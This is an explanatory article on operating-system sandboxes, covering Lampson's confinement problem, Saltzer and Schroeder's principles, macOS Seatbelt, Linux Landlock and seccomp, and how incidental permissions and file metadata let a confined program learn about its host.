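# Incidental permissions in sandboxes and the information they leak

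## Confinement, least privilege and deny-by-default sandboxes

A sandbox is a mechanism that uses a set of rules to limit what a running program can read, change or contact. Web browsers use sandboxes for the code that draws pages, Apple's phones use them for every third-party app, and developers now use them for AI agents that write and run code. Most sandboxes deny by default, which means that the rules list the operations the program may perform and the operating system refuses everything else. The list is usually longer than the task suggests, because even a program that only adds up the figures in one file must load system libraries, look up the path to the file and, if it prints a date, read the time zone. An incidental permission is one that the program's runtime needs but the task itself does not call for. Many of these seemingly harmless permissions let the confined program learn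 something about its host, the computer it runs on.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Confining a program means running it so that it cannot pass information to anyone but its caller. The problem goes back to the shared computers of the early 1970s, which ran strangers' programs side by side. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer program that uses a service, owned by someone else, to process its data. Lampson assumed that the customer could already keep the service away from everything except its input. The service could still compute wrong answers, but the customer would have those answers as evidence and could claim restitution. It could also pass the input to its owner, and the customer would generally never find out.

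Lampson noted that confinement guarantees only that a program will not leak information, so a program that works unconfined may fail when confined. People who write sandbox policies today want programs to keep working as well, and they accept incidental permissions to achieve that.

The note lists six ways a service can leak data, plus a preliminary case numbered zero. In that case, a service with memory stores the data and returns it the next time its owner calls. The service can also write the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory. It can create a temporary file, which no reasonable system forbids, and let the owner read it before the work ends. It can also send the data through the system's ordinary facility for passing messages between programs.

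The remaining examples are subtler. The owner must receive a copy of the bill, so the service can encode data in the amount. Lampson thought that a strict format for bills could limit this to a few bits or tens of bits. File locks can also leak data. Some systems stop one program from writing a file while another has it open for reading. A service with only permission to read such a file can therefore send data by opening and closing it in a pattern, which an outside program can detect by trying to write to the file. The service can also signal through the load on the machine. By varying how much it computes and uses the disk, it changes the speed at which other programs run, and one of those programs can measure the change. This signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get a message through as long as the effect is not exactly zero. He credited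 the lock and load examples to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

Lampson sorted the leaks into three classes. Storage channels, where he put files, messages and the file lock, use anything the operating system stores that the service can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are effects nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the system.

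Lampson's first rule for blocking leaks, total isolation, is that a confined program makes no calls on any other program. This is enough for a program that keeps no memory between calls, but Lampson called it "quite impractical". "Any other program" includes the operating system. The lock example shows that an innocent-looking request to the system can leak information. The load example shows that work the program never explicitly requests can also leak information, as when the system moves the program's memory to disk or gives another program a turn. Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Confinement Problem*, a review written forty years later, that a totally isolated process produces no results and uses no processor, storage or network.

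The second rule, transitivity, is looser. A confined program may call another program if that program is also confined or if the customer trusts it. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and it has to close every channel itself. For the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller determines everything that the confined program puts into them. The customer in effect writes the bill, and the service may decline the job. The operating system must then make the program's real behaviour match what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. Lampson conceded that this could take a lot of resources. If the customer can accept some leakage, a less demanding option is to bound the capacity of the covert channels, the rate at which they can carry information.

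The scheme's weak point is that someone has to list the channels before blocking them. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and he treated his own examples as a sufficient list only for the sake of a plausibility argument. Crowell and colleagues describe a method by Kemmerer that uses a matrix to check every shared resource against every system operation, which gives better assurance that no channel is missing but no guarantee. They also describe HiStar, a research operating system with information-flow rules built into its most basic parts. HiStar handled storage channels well, but its model did not cover timing channels. It was also not fully compatible with Unix, so developers might have had to port or rewrite their software. Few operators will accept that, which is why the sandboxes in common use attempt less than confinement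 in Lampson's sense.

### Least privilege and deny by default

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. The best known is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the full passenger list, because only the boarding job needs it. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

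Which permissions a program needs depends on how its job is defined. A user opens a photo editor to edit photographs, but the editor's runtime also has to find fonts, load libraries and work out which language to display. A policy can therefore follow least privilege strictly and still contain many grants (entries that allow an operation on a resource) that the user would not recognise as part of the task.

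Deny by default is another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles. They called it "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. If the photo editor's policy lists only a folder of photographs, the system refuses access to the tax returns in the next folder, even if nobody thought to forbid it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A missing permission makes the program fail, which somebody notices quickly, whereas a missing prohibition gives the program access that normal use may never reveal.

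The argument for deny by default is sound, but it does not protect against grants that are too broad. Someone complains when a grant is so narrow that the program breaks, but an overly broad grant breaks nothing and can go unnoticed, which is the problem Saltzer and Schroeder saw with lists of prohibitions. Complaints therefore mostly push a deny-by-default list towards more and broader entries.

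The system applies the list when a program makes a system call. An ordinary program cannot operate the disk or the network card itself, so it sends a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, and waits for the reply. To open a file, for instance, it supplies the path, and the kernel returns either a handle for reading the file or an error. Saltzer and Schroeder also called for complete mediation, a check on every access to every object, and system calls are the natural point for such checks. But every program on the machine shares the kernel, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned, in their principle of least common mechanism, that every mechanism shared by several users is a potential path for information between them.

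### Side channels and covert channels

Two terms describe information that travels by such paths, depending on whether the source cooperates. In a side channel, the source does not cooperate, and an observer infers something about a victim from effects the victim does not control. In the standard example, Kocher showed that the time a cryptographic operation takes can reveal the secret information it is processing. The encryption program works correctly and sends nothing to the observer.

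In a covert channel, the sender leaks information deliberately. Crowell and colleagues give the example of Keyboard JitterBug, a device that records keystrokes and then slightly varies when it passes them to the computer. Someone who watches the timing of the computer's network traffic can recover the recorded text from these variations. *BETA* (2024), a paper on timing attacks in processors, likewise distinguishes a malicious sender from a trusted program that leaks its secret inadvertently. A covert channel can therefore carry only information the sender already has. *A Scheduling-Aware Defense Against Prefetching-Based Side-Channel Attacks* (2024) excludes covert channels from its scope because they have no victim process, so no process has an incentive to defend itself.

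A confined program uses a covert channel when it signals data it holds to a partner outside. It can also exploit a side channel, without a partner, by watching the host to work out what other programs are doing. Lampson's note is only about leaks from the confined program, but incidental permissions matter in both cases.

The meaning of "covert channel" has changed since 1973, which makes older papers confusing. Lampson's covert channels did not include storage. Kemmerer later counted file locks and similar indicators as covert channels, arguing that they are not data objects, and Wray objected that channels do not divide cleanly into storage and timing. The US standards body NIST now defines a "covert storage channel", a term that would have made no sense in Lampson's scheme. It defines a covert channel in general as one that two cooperating parties use to break the security policy without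 exceeding their "access authorizations". A sandbox that only checks each request against a list of permitted ones will not detect such a channel, because every request is on the list.

### How the main mechanisms decide a request

Operating systems differ in what the kernel examines when it makes that comparison, and this determines which rules a policy author can write.

**Seatbelt.** macOS sandboxes programs with a kernel extension now named Sandbox and formerly Seatbelt. According to *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024), the kernel has around 300 hooks, which are points early in the handling of a request where it can call the extension to decide whether to allow the request. The extension translates the hook into a named operation, such as reading a file, and checks it first against a policy that covers every process and then against the program's own policy. A typical policy starts by denying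 everything and then lists exceptions. Each exception can carry conditions, such as the path, the type of file or the name of a system service; macOS 15 has about 90 kinds of condition. If the policy allows it, another process can also give the running program a token that grants access to one more resource. Policy writers can therefore specify very precisely which resources a program may access, but they cannot write a rule about what it does with the information it reads.

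**Landlock.** Traditionally, only administrators set access-control policies on Linux. Salaün's *Landlock* presents a mechanism that lets any program restrict itself. The program ties permissions to directories, and each permission covers everything beneath the directory. The program can add more layers of rules later, up to 16, but can never remove one, and a request succeeds only if every layer allows it. According to the kernel's *Landlock* documentation (Salaün, 2026), Landlock denies by default only the kinds of action that the program has declared it wants to control. It leaves all others open except moving or linking files between directories, so that a kernel update doesn't tighten an existing sandbox and break the program inside. Network rules name a port and not an address, so a policy can allow connections to the port for name lookups but cannot limit them to one server. Landlock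 still cannot control some requests, including the one that returns a file's size and dates.

**Seccomp**, also on Linux, filters system calls by their number and raw arguments. A filter can allow a call, make it return an error or kill the process, but it cannot follow a pointer. A request to open a file contains the memory address of the path, not the path itself, so a filter can forbid opening files altogether but cannot allow one file and refuse another. The restriction is deliberate because it prevents a race in which a program changes the text at that address between the check and its use. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." It is a way to reduce the amount of kernel code that a program can reach. A filter can also refer a call to a helper program, which may look at the path, but the Linux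 kernel documentation for version 6.16 advises that the helper copy the arguments before deciding, to avoid the same race.

**Namespaces and containers.** A container is a group of processes that runs on the host's kernel but has its own view of files, processes and network. Linux builds containers from namespaces. There are eight types, according to the Linux man-pages (*namespaces(7)*), covering mounted file systems, process numbers, network devices, user numbers, the host name, message queues, the root of the resource-control hierarchy and two of the system's clocks. A namespace changes what a request refers to, not whether it is allowed. For example, process number 1 inside a container is a different process from number 1 on the host. Salaün stresses that namespaces create views of resources and do not enforce access policies. They cannot express a rule such as "this program may read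 but not write". Anything without a namespace type looks the same from inside the container as from outside.

OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix-like system, lets a program restrict its own operations with *pledge* and its access to files with *unveil*. With pledge, a program states which of roughly three dozen groups of operations it will need from then on, such as reading files or using the network. It can give groups up later but not get them back, and if it attempts anything outside them, the kernel normally kills it. The groups are easy to understand but too coarse to specify individual files, which unveil can do. The first call to unveil hides the entire file system except for the path given, and further calls add paths, each with some combination of read, write, execute and create permission. If a program tries to open a path that no rule covers, the kernel reports that the file does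 not exist, rather than that access is forbidden. Both tools depend on a cooperative developer who knows the program well. Unveil's restrictions are lost when the program starts another one, and the manual calls it dangerous to remove arbitrary parts of the file system from arbitrary programs, because programs "misbehave badly when their files unexpectedly disappear".

**Virtual machines.** A virtual machine gives the confined program a whole simulated computer with its own operating system. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder described one as having a virtual processor, a region of memory, some input and output streams, and an isolated area of long-term storage. In their simplest version, the hardware checks every memory address against a lower and an upper limit and refuses any address outside them. When a program in the guest loads a library or reads the time zone, it reads the guest's copy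 rather than the host's. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the only sign of the others within each virtual machine is that it runs more slowly than usual, which is another instance of Lampson's load example.

The host can observe only the guest's demands for disk, memory and network. Salaün notes that the host cannot determine why the guest is using a shared resource, because a separate operating system manages what happens inside the guest. The host can withhold the network from the whole guest, but it cannot allow one program in the guest to use the network and deny it to another. Salaün considers virtual machines a sensible choice where host and guest share little. When they have to share more, the isolation makes that difficult. Crowell and colleagues discuss Terra, a system that offered sealed virtual machines for sensitive work. They observe that a user may be unable to download a file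 into one, since a machine meant for confinement should not have Internet access.

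## What makes a permission incidental, and why programs need it

A permission is incidental to a task if the program can't do the task without it, but someone could fully describe the task, including what counts as a correct result, without mentioning the resource. Access to the same resource can be incidental to one task and not to another. A program that converts meeting times between cities is about time zones, so its access to the time zone tables is a task permission. A program that stamps the date on a receipt needs the same tables, but nobody would mention them when explaining what it does, so its access is incidental.

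### What it takes to print the date

Suppose a program prints today's date in the user's language, and its sandbox allows nothing by default. The task itself requires reading the clock, reading the user's language setting and writing a line of output. With only those three permissions, the program normally would not start.

Most programs rely on shared libraries for some of their code. A helper called the loader finds these libraries and puts them in memory before the program's own code runs. According to the Linux man-pages' *ld.so(8)*, every Linux program needs the loader unless its developer built the library code into the program (static linking). The policy therefore has to let the program read and execute operating system files.

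**Path lookup.** The loader has to search for each library. It tries any directories named in the program, any named in an environment variable (a setting that a program inherits from whatever started it), a cache file that lists known libraries, and finally the standard system directories. Many of these attempts fail. A log of system calls on the development site of VyOS, an operating system for routers, shows the loader looking for one library in several places, including directories that do not exist, before it opens the cache. In another log, from the libvirt mailing list, a small test program starts by checking for an optional file of extra libraries, which is missing on that machine. These checks are part of a normal start, so a sandbox that killed the program for checking for a missing file would stop it before it did any work.

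**System parameters.** The loader picks libraries built for the processor's features when they are available. On many machines, the kernel passes the processor type to each new program in a block of start-up data, so the program doesn't need to request it. The program may have to request other facts, such as the size of the blocks in which the kernel allocates memory.

Computers generally keep time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and a library converts it to the local time zone. According to *tzset(3)* in the Linux man-pages, the conversion functions load the time zone automatically, so a programmer who only wanted a date may not know that the program reads a file. By default that file is `/etc/localtime`, though an environment variable can name a different one. If the library cannot read the file, it uses UTC and reports no error. A user in Auckland, which is 12 hours ahead of UTC in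 winter, would see yesterday's date from midnight until noon. A program that gives a wrong answer therefore has to count as failing at its task. A policy author who checks only that the program runs could remove permission to read the file without noticing that the dates are wrong.

The library also needs the user's conventions for writing dates. According to the Linux man-pages' *locale(7)*, it looks for a language setting first in an environment variable that overrides all the others, then in one for the relevant category (here, dates and times), and then in a general default. The library reads the names of the months from data files, usually a shared archive under `/usr/lib/locale`. The task description mentions the user's language but not the archive, so the setting belongs to the task and access to the archive is incidental.

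How a program behaves without the language data depends on how its developer handled the error. *setlocale problems / "initialization failed" in Rawhide*, by Jones, describes how libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines, failed to initialise on a development version of Fedora Linux because the language data was missing, although managing virtual machines has nothing to do with language. Jones suggested either making libvirt require the English language package or ignoring the error, as libvirt's own command-line tool already did. Ignoring the error would let libvirt do the same job without the data. A grant can thus be incidental to one version of a program and unnecessary for the next, even though the task has not changed.

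### Telling incidental permissions from other kinds of access

A careless over-grant is an entry that the program could do its job without. Often, though, an entry is partly necessary and partly too broad. If the date program's policy allows everything under `/usr`, removing that entry breaks the program, so the whole entry looks necessary. The policy's author has to try narrower entries to find out how much access the program uses. The worked example in Salaün's Landlock manual allows a program to read and execute everything under `/usr`, although the manual recommends attaching permissions as far down the directory tree as possible. The broad entry is easier to write, and it keeps working when an update moves a library.

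Programs have some access without being granted it because the mechanism cannot block it. Landlock cannot yet restrict requests that read a file's size and dates, test whether it is accessible, lock it, or change its owner. A program can make these requests under even the strictest Landlock policy, subject to the system's other controls. To block them, the operator needs another mechanism or a newer kernel. Landlock also could not restrict UDP, one of the two main protocols for sending data over the Internet, until the tenth version of its interface.

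A vulnerability is different again, because it gives a program access that the policy was supposed to refuse. Landlock once had a flaw in how it treated directories moved out of a mirrored part of the file system. In some complex set-ups, a program could gain wider access rights by renaming or linking files there. The kernel developers fixed this by checking the rights that apply on both sides of the mirror. Programs that follow the rules can keep working after such a fix, whereas removing an incidental permission breaks them.

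Developers usually find out which permissions a program needs by trial and error. Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox*, part of the documentation for the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, tells them to start with a policy that denies everything, run the program and log each refusal. For each refused resource they then choose between three responses:

- If the program needs the resource, they grant it.
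- If the program needs it only in a controlled way, the main browser process supplies it on request, an arrangement called brokering.
- If the program does not need it but asks anyway, they fix the code.

A log of refusals records what a program requested, but a person has to judge whether each request reflects a need. The log also covers only the code that ran. Chromium warns developers to test thoroughly with the sandbox on, because its unit tests run outside the sandbox. If a program looks up the time zone only when a user exports a report, a developer who never exports one when testing will leave out that permission.

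### Compilers, name lookups and network ports

Some grants are hard to classify because people can reasonably describe the same task in different ways. A compiler that translates a C program reads header files, which declare the functions that libraries provide. The source code names some of these headers, so a full description of the task covers them. Those headers usually include others that the programmer never mentioned, but the compiler cannot finish without them, so access to them is incidental. The classification also depends on where the program will run. The host machine's own headers are part of the task if the user wants a program for that machine, but a grant to read them is an over-grant if the program is for another machine, which needs different headers.

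A resolver, the code that turns a name such as example.com into a network address, usually checks a local list called the hosts file before it asks a server. Most public names resolve without the file, so a program that contacts one public server usually does not need access to it. But a company's internal machines may be listed only there, and an administrator may have used the file to redirect or block a name. A program that must resolve every name the way the rest of the machine does will fail on some names without the file, so for that program the grant is incidental. The removal test has to cover all the inputs the task allows, because one successful lookup does not show that the others will succeed.

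In Salaün's example, a program that looks up names over the network needs permission to contact port 53, where name servers listen, over both UDP and TCP. It also needs permission to use a local UDP port picked by the kernel, because the kernel automatically assigns one when the UDP socket sends its first message. A description of a name lookup wouldn't usually mention the local port, but the UDP lookup fails without permission to use it.

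### Apple's profile for WebKit

The date program needs only a handful of incidental permissions, while a browser needs hundreds. Apple runs much of WebKit, the engine that draws web pages in Safari, in a confined process because the pages come from strangers. Apple has published a version of that process's Seatbelt policy, or profile, with copyright dates up to 2020. The profile starts by denying everything and then lists what the process may do.

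Everything the date program needed has a matching entry there. The process may load code from the system's library directories and read the time zone database. It may also read the metadata of `/etc/localtime`, and of `/etc`, `/tmp` and `/var`, which on macOS are links the system must follow to reach the real directories. These metadata entries are redundant, because an earlier line already allows the process to read the metadata of almost any file.

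The profile also blocks access to all system parameters except those that match seven patterns and 27 that it lists by name, including the amount of memory, the processor model and the computer's host name. It allows the process to read 29 groups of preferences, including settings for the mouse and trackpad. On systems that support filtering by system call, it allows more than 150 calls, and the kernel kills the process for attempting any other.

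Apple's engineers left comments on many of the entries. Some give a reason that a user would recognise, such as custom styles for video captions, while others record doubts. An entry for a networking library covers a call that always fails, and the comment beside it reads "Not technically needed, but the code needs changing". The profile allows the process to read keyboard layouts and input methods because Apple's application framework loads them at start-up. According to the comment, this step is unnecessary, but Apple cannot block it yet. Above a grant for a Bluetooth service, an engineer wrote "Confirm this is unused". The keyboard entry is incidental as long as WebKit uses that framework, while the Bluetooth entry is probably an over-grant that nobody had yet risked removing.

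The profile has grown from 272 lines (12,589 bytes) in an older version, copied in Debian's *com.apple.WebProcess.sb.in*, to nearly 60,000 characters in Apple's later file. But older profiles were short partly because they imported other lists, so length is a poor measure of how much a profile allows. Chromium's *com.apple.WebKit.SharedWorkerProcess.sb*, a copy of another WebKit profile, has only two rules, which deny everything and then import `system.sb`, a base list that comes with macOS. It therefore allows whatever is on that list. Apple later copied the base rules into the main WebKit profile so that its engineers could delete the ones WebKit did not need. It also stopped importing the list for a core system library, because that list allowed unnecessary access to the clipboard. Apple's early profile had listed the clipboard service, and the later one denies access to it.

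The same thing happened with the system parameters. A newer version of the WebKit profile, with copyright dates up to 2022, names 50 of them, almost twice as many as before. Most of the increase comes from replacing patterns with exact names, which leaves less room for access that nobody considered. The number of patterns fell from seven to three. For example, the old profile allowed any parameter that looked like a cache size, while the new one lists the cache sizes the process may read.

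Apple also collects data on which grants the process uses. Many entries carry a telemetry flag, and according to one comment, the data suggest that WebKit needs a certain grant only on ARM processors, which further logging should confirm. Vollan (2024), in *[macOS] Reduce sandbox telemetry*, cut back the logging on macOS, and Vollan (2025), in *[iOS][WebContent] Gate some syscalls on developer mode*, made some system calls on Apple's phones depend on whether the device is in developer mode. Firefox also needs such grants. Its macOS profile, as shown on the code-browsing site Searchfox, lets web content contact the system service that looks up user accounts.

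### Whether a useful program must learn about its host

The date program and WebKit both suggest a general argument:

1. Useful programs rely on a runtime.
2. The runtime reads state that the program shares with the host.
3. Shared state carries information about the host.
4. A useful program therefore learns something about its host, even when confined.

Each premise holds for most software, but each has exceptions.

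A program can do useful work with almost no runtime. One that adds up numbers from a file that is already open needs little more than permission to read, write and exit, though nobody has a practical way to write a browser that does only those things. Chromium describes a common way to get close to this minimum, in which a process opens the resources it needs before applying the sandbox, so the policy can be very short. But the process can still use whatever it opened earlier, even if the policy would now refuse it, and anything it has already read stays in its memory. Opening files early therefore shortens the list of grants without necessarily reducing the information available to the program. Static linking also removes the need for some permissions, because the program no longer uses the loader or separate library files, but the date program still has to find out the time zone.

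The claim that the runtime reads shared state is easier to dispute, because an operator can often supply a private copy. Linux lets a program use its own libraries, time zone tables and language files, and a virtual machine provides a private operating system. Sharing files is therefore mostly a convenience, which operators can give up if they accept some drawbacks.

However, a private copy does not help when the task depends on the fact itself. An operator can block `/etc/localtime` and put the time zone in an environment variable instead. The manual's example for New Zealand is a short string that gives the zone's abbreviations, its offsets from UTC and the dates when the clocks change. A program that reads this string learns the user's time zone, as it would from the file. Supplying only the current offset would reveal less and still let the program print today's date, but the program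 would learn the offset. If the operator supplies UTC instead, the program learns nothing about where the user is, but it prints the wrong date in Auckland every winter morning.

The operator also cannot copy everything for each sandbox. Containers still share the host's kernel, and virtual machines still share its processor, so a program can send Lampson's signal by varying the load on the machine.

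The third premise, that shared state carries information about the host, is true of only some shared state. The special file `/dev/zero` returns an endless stream of zeros on every machine, so reading it does not help a program tell one host from another. A system library that is identical on every copy of an operating system release identifies only the release. If a fraction *p* of the machines a program might be on share a value, reading that value gives log₂(1/*p*) bits of information about which machine it is. This is zero bits if all the machines share the value and three bits if one in eight does. WebKit's profile allows the process to read hardware properties including the machine's serial number, which identifies the individual machine.

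Despite these objections, a narrower form of the conclusion holds. If a program's correct output depends on a fact about the host or its user, the sandbox must give the program enough of that fact to produce the output. What else the program can access depends on how its developers built the runtime and how much effort the operator makes. A statically linked date program with a single language file and a bare offset from UTC would have access to the user's language, the offset and whatever the kernel and processor reveal to any program. The ordinary version can also detect which libraries the host has installed and read any other language data its policy allows, none of which it needs to print a date.

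## Path metadata: what a program learns about files it cannot read

A program can find out whether its host has a particular library without opening the file, by querying the kernel about the library's path. Path metadata means facts about a file other than its contents, including whether it exists, its size, owner and type, and when programs last read or changed it. Many sandbox policies let a program read file contents in only a few directories but read metadata across the whole disk, because programs use metadata to find the files they may read.

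### How the kernel resolves a path

The kernel resolves a path one directory at a time. When a program asks for `/home/anna/thesis/notes.txt`, the kernel starts at the process's root directory because the path begins with a slash, according to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*. It looks for `home` there, then for `anna` inside `home`, and so on to the last name.

A process needs search permission on every directory along a path. Search permission lets it reach an entry whose name it already has, while read permission lets it list the names in the directory. With search permission alone, a process can reach `thesis` in Anna's home directory but cannot list what else is there. If the process lacks search permission, the kernel returns an error without looking for the next name. If it has permission but the name is missing, the kernel returns a different error.

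A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path, which the kernel resolves before continuing. A single request can therefore pass through directories that do not appear in the path the programmer wrote. On macOS, a request for `/etc/localtime` goes through `/private/etc` and ends in the time zone database, because both `/etc` and `localtime` are links. A sandbox whose policy lists only `/etc/localtime` may refuse the request.

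Agent Safehouse's *Policy Architecture* describes a tool that writes macOS sandbox policies for coding agents. The tool checks whether the system paths in its built-in read rules are links on the current host. If one is, the tool adds grants for the real target and the directories above that target, so one line in a policy can become several.

Programs also request metadata directly. The system call `stat` returns the metadata of the file at the end of a path. If that file is a link, `stat` follows it, whereas `lstat` describes the link itself, according to Debian's *path_resolution(7)*. The library function `realpath` turns a path into an equivalent one without links, so it must check which parts are links. A build tool compares the modification times of source and compiled files to decide what to recompile. A program with an optional settings file checks whether the user has created one.

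### What breaks without metadata

*seatbelt-sandboxer*, a guide for AI coding assistants by the security company Trail of Bits, includes a starter profile that denies everything by default. The profile then lets the program launch other programs, read system parameters and read the metadata of every file on the machine. A separate rule lets it read file contents in system directories such as `/usr` and `/System`, temporary directories and the program's working directory. Trail of Bits says programs need the broad metadata access to resolve paths, and that it does not expose file contents.

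One common failure listed in the guide is a "not found" error for files that exist, which occurs when the profile lacks the metadata rule. macOS normally reports a sandbox refusal as "Operation not permitted", the message Trail of Bits expects when a sandboxed program tries to read a private key. The guide does not explain the difference, but one likely cause is that some libraries treat any failed check as a missing file. For example, Apple's documentation for its standard existence check says the check returns "no" for a file the app cannot reach. A user who sees the "not found" error will probably look for a missing file before suspecting the sandbox.

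Others have made the same choice as Trail of Bits. Chromium's common macOS policy (2017) lets the browser's helper processes read metadata for every path under the root directory so that `realpath` works, according to a comment in the policy. Apple's WebKit profile allows reading metadata for almost any file.

A narrower rule can work, though. Agent Safehouse grants metadata-only access to the root directory, the directories leading to the user's home directory, and the home directory itself. This lets programs reach the files in the home directory that other rules allow. The Trail of Bits rule is therefore broader than many programs need. For example, a program that reads two settings files in the home directory does not need the dates of every photograph on the disk.

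The two projects also disagree about what the permission covers. Trail of Bits says it includes directory listing. According to Agent Safehouse, a program with metadata-only access to the home directory can call `stat` on it but cannot list it. Agent Safehouse is probably right, since the names in a directory are its contents. The disagreement matters because a program that can list directories can collect every name on the disk, while one that can only call `stat` has to know or guess each name first.

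### What metadata can disclose

Many names are easy to guess. Applications install themselves in standard places, so a program can check those places to find out which applications the host has. If it can also read file sizes, it may identify the version, because every copy of a given release has the same size. Home directories are usually named after the user's login name, so a program can confirm a guessed login name by checking whether the matching directory exists. Project folders are harder to guess, but people often name them after a client or a product.

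Each check reveals little, but the results add up. Suppose one machine in eight has a certain application. Finding it gives the program three bits of information about which machine it is on, and not finding it gives about 0.2 bits, so the check yields about 0.54 bits on average. If people installed each application independently of the others, twenty checks for equally rare applications would yield about 11 bits, enough to single out one machine among roughly 1,900. In practice, a machine with one developer tool tends to have several, so the real figure is lower.

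Times and sizes also reveal activity. The modification time of a document shows when someone last worked on it. A directory's modification time changes whenever any program adds, removes or renames something in it, so a sandboxed program can detect activity there even if it knows none of the names inside. It can also watch a log file or a mailbox grow by checking its size repeatedly.

In *Sandbox Doesn’t Protect Files From stat()*, Tsai discusses a case in which file names were sensitive. Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer, had found that an app could read metadata in folders that macOS was supposed to protect. In one such folder, Safari stored website data in files named after the sites. An app could therefore learn which sites the user had visited from the names, and roughly when from the modification dates. Johnson published the finding almost a year after reporting it to Apple, which was still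 investigating. Tsai had noticed the same behaviour by accident. One of his apps checked for a file in a protected folder to find out whether it had full disk access, and the check succeeded even when the app lacked that access.

One commenter on Tsai's post doubted that Apple considered this a privacy issue, because the protection seemed designed to keep apps from reading the websites' data. Even if that is right, the file names still reveal the user's browsing history. Tsai suggested that apps with sensitive data should perhaps obscure their file names.

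Apple has treated metadata as worth protecting in at least one other place. A test in its kernel source, *sandbox_fstat*, covers a program that opens a file only for writing and then requests its metadata. If the sandbox profile explicitly denies access to metadata, the request should fail, and the test's description classes a successful request as "information disclosure". The Trail of Bits profile, however, allows access to metadata, so a program that reads it under that profile breaks no rule.

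### Absent and forbidden files

A program can learn that a file exists even when a policy denies it all access to that file. Noack (2026), a Google engineer who works on Landlock, demonstrated this in a kernel mailing list discussion, *landlock: Pathname-based UNIX connect() control*. Landlock is the Linux mechanism that lets programs restrict themselves. Noack ran a program under a Landlock policy that gave it no access to the current directory. The program could not list the directory, but when it tried to read a file there, the kernel returned "Permission denied" if the file existed and "No such file or directory" if it did not.

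Noack attributed the leak to the error codes, but Salaün (2026), who maintains Landlock, replied in the same thread that the cause is Landlock's inability to restrict path resolution. Salaün added that there are several ways to infer that a file is present, and that they also work with AppArmor and Tomoyo, two other Linux access-control systems. Salaün's explanation is more fundamental, because even if Landlock returned "No such file or directory" for every refused read, the program could still call `stat` on the same path and learn whether the file exists.

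Under traditional Unix permissions, when a process lacks search permission for a directory, the kernel stops before it looks for the next name in the path, so the error is the same whether or not the file exists. Landlock checks a request to read a file only after the kernel has found the file, so a missing file produces a different error from a forbidden one. The table compares the errors a program gets when it tries to open a file under four arrangements.

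| Arrangement | The file exists but the program may not read it | The file does not exist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landlock policy that denies reading | Permission denied | No such file |
| Directory without search permission | Permission denied | Permission denied |
| OpenBSD's unveil, for a path no rule covers | No such file | No such file |
| Private file tree that leaves the file out | No such file | No such file |

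Denying search permission on a directory hides everything inside it, but not the directory itself. Because ordinary Unix permissions apply to users and groups, removing search permission also locks out the user's other programs if the confined program runs under the user's own account.

### Landlock and the planned fix

Landlock's file permissions cover actions such as reading, writing, executing and creating files, but not path lookup. Salaün's documentation for October 2026 still lists nine groups of system calls that Landlock cannot restrict. They include `stat`, `access` (which tests whether a file is accessible) and `chdir` (which changes the program's working directory). The usual ownership rules still apply to the listed calls that change a file's permissions or dates, but these rules offer little protection when the program runs under the account that owns the files.

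*Landlock and O_PATH* (Nainar, 2022) describes a program whose policy denied every kind of file access that Landlock could then control. The program could still open a directory with the O_PATH flag, which gives only a reference to the path. The attempt succeeds if the directory exists, so the program can use it as an "oracle" for finding directories. Nainar had expected that denying permission to read directories would block this.

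Salaün confirmed that the program could do this and stressed that the reference gives no access to the contents of a file or directory. Landlock's goal at the time was to protect data. Salaün planned to protect metadata, such as the existence of a path, in later versions, but the kernel's framework for security modules had to change first.

Nainar then asked whether a later kernel might start blocking such requests under an existing permission. Salaün ruled this out, because a Landlock permission never changes its meaning, and proposed a new one for walking along paths. In May 2022 Salaün added tests to keep the current behaviour unchanged. Developers of existing sandboxes will therefore have to adopt the new permission and release an update to benefit from the fix.

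The question came up again in 2024, when Ali Polatel, who develops a Linux sandbox named sydbox, reported that a program under Landlock could move into `/tmp` although its policy allowed only `/usr` and `/lib`. The program could not list or read anything there, so Polatel saw at most a potential information leak and asked whether it was a bug or a feature. Salaün (2024), in *Re: Article: State of Sandboxing in Linux*, called it "neither a bug nor a feature", but a limitation the documentation already described. Salaün also conceded that sandbox tools built on Landlock may mislead users into thinking Landlock can deny this kind of access.

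There is a good case for protecting data first, because contents are usually more sensitive than names and dates, and waiting for the kernel framework to change would have left users without any of Landlock's protection. But protecting only data is not enough when the names themselves are sensitive, as they were in Safari's folder. A warning in the kernel documentation also does little to help someone who uses Landlock through another tool. That person sees a policy that lists `/usr` and may reasonably conclude that the program can see only `/usr`.

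The fix is difficult because of where the kernel consults its security modules. SELinux, an older access-control system, can already restrict directory searches. It reads a label stored with each file, so it can decide from the inode, the kernel's record of the file, without needing the path. Landlock's rules cover whole directory trees, so it needs the file's position in the tree, which the inode does not contain. Landlock also cannot rely on labels, because it has to work for programs without administrator rights.

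Demi Marie Obenour, another participant in the 2026 thread, suggested two ways round this. Landlock could keep its own table of inodes, or it could follow the kernel's path resolution and update its state at each step. Salaün rejected the table because it would still lack the file hierarchy. On the second idea, Salaün replied that the kernel makes most of its inode checks where it has no path information, and warned against slowing down or complicating the file system code. Salaün still encouraged Obenour to test the idea and submit a proposal.

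Noack considered path control one of the harder requests for Landlock. A simple version would be easy to write, but it would add a check to path lookup, which the kernel performs constantly, so even a small delay could slow the whole system.

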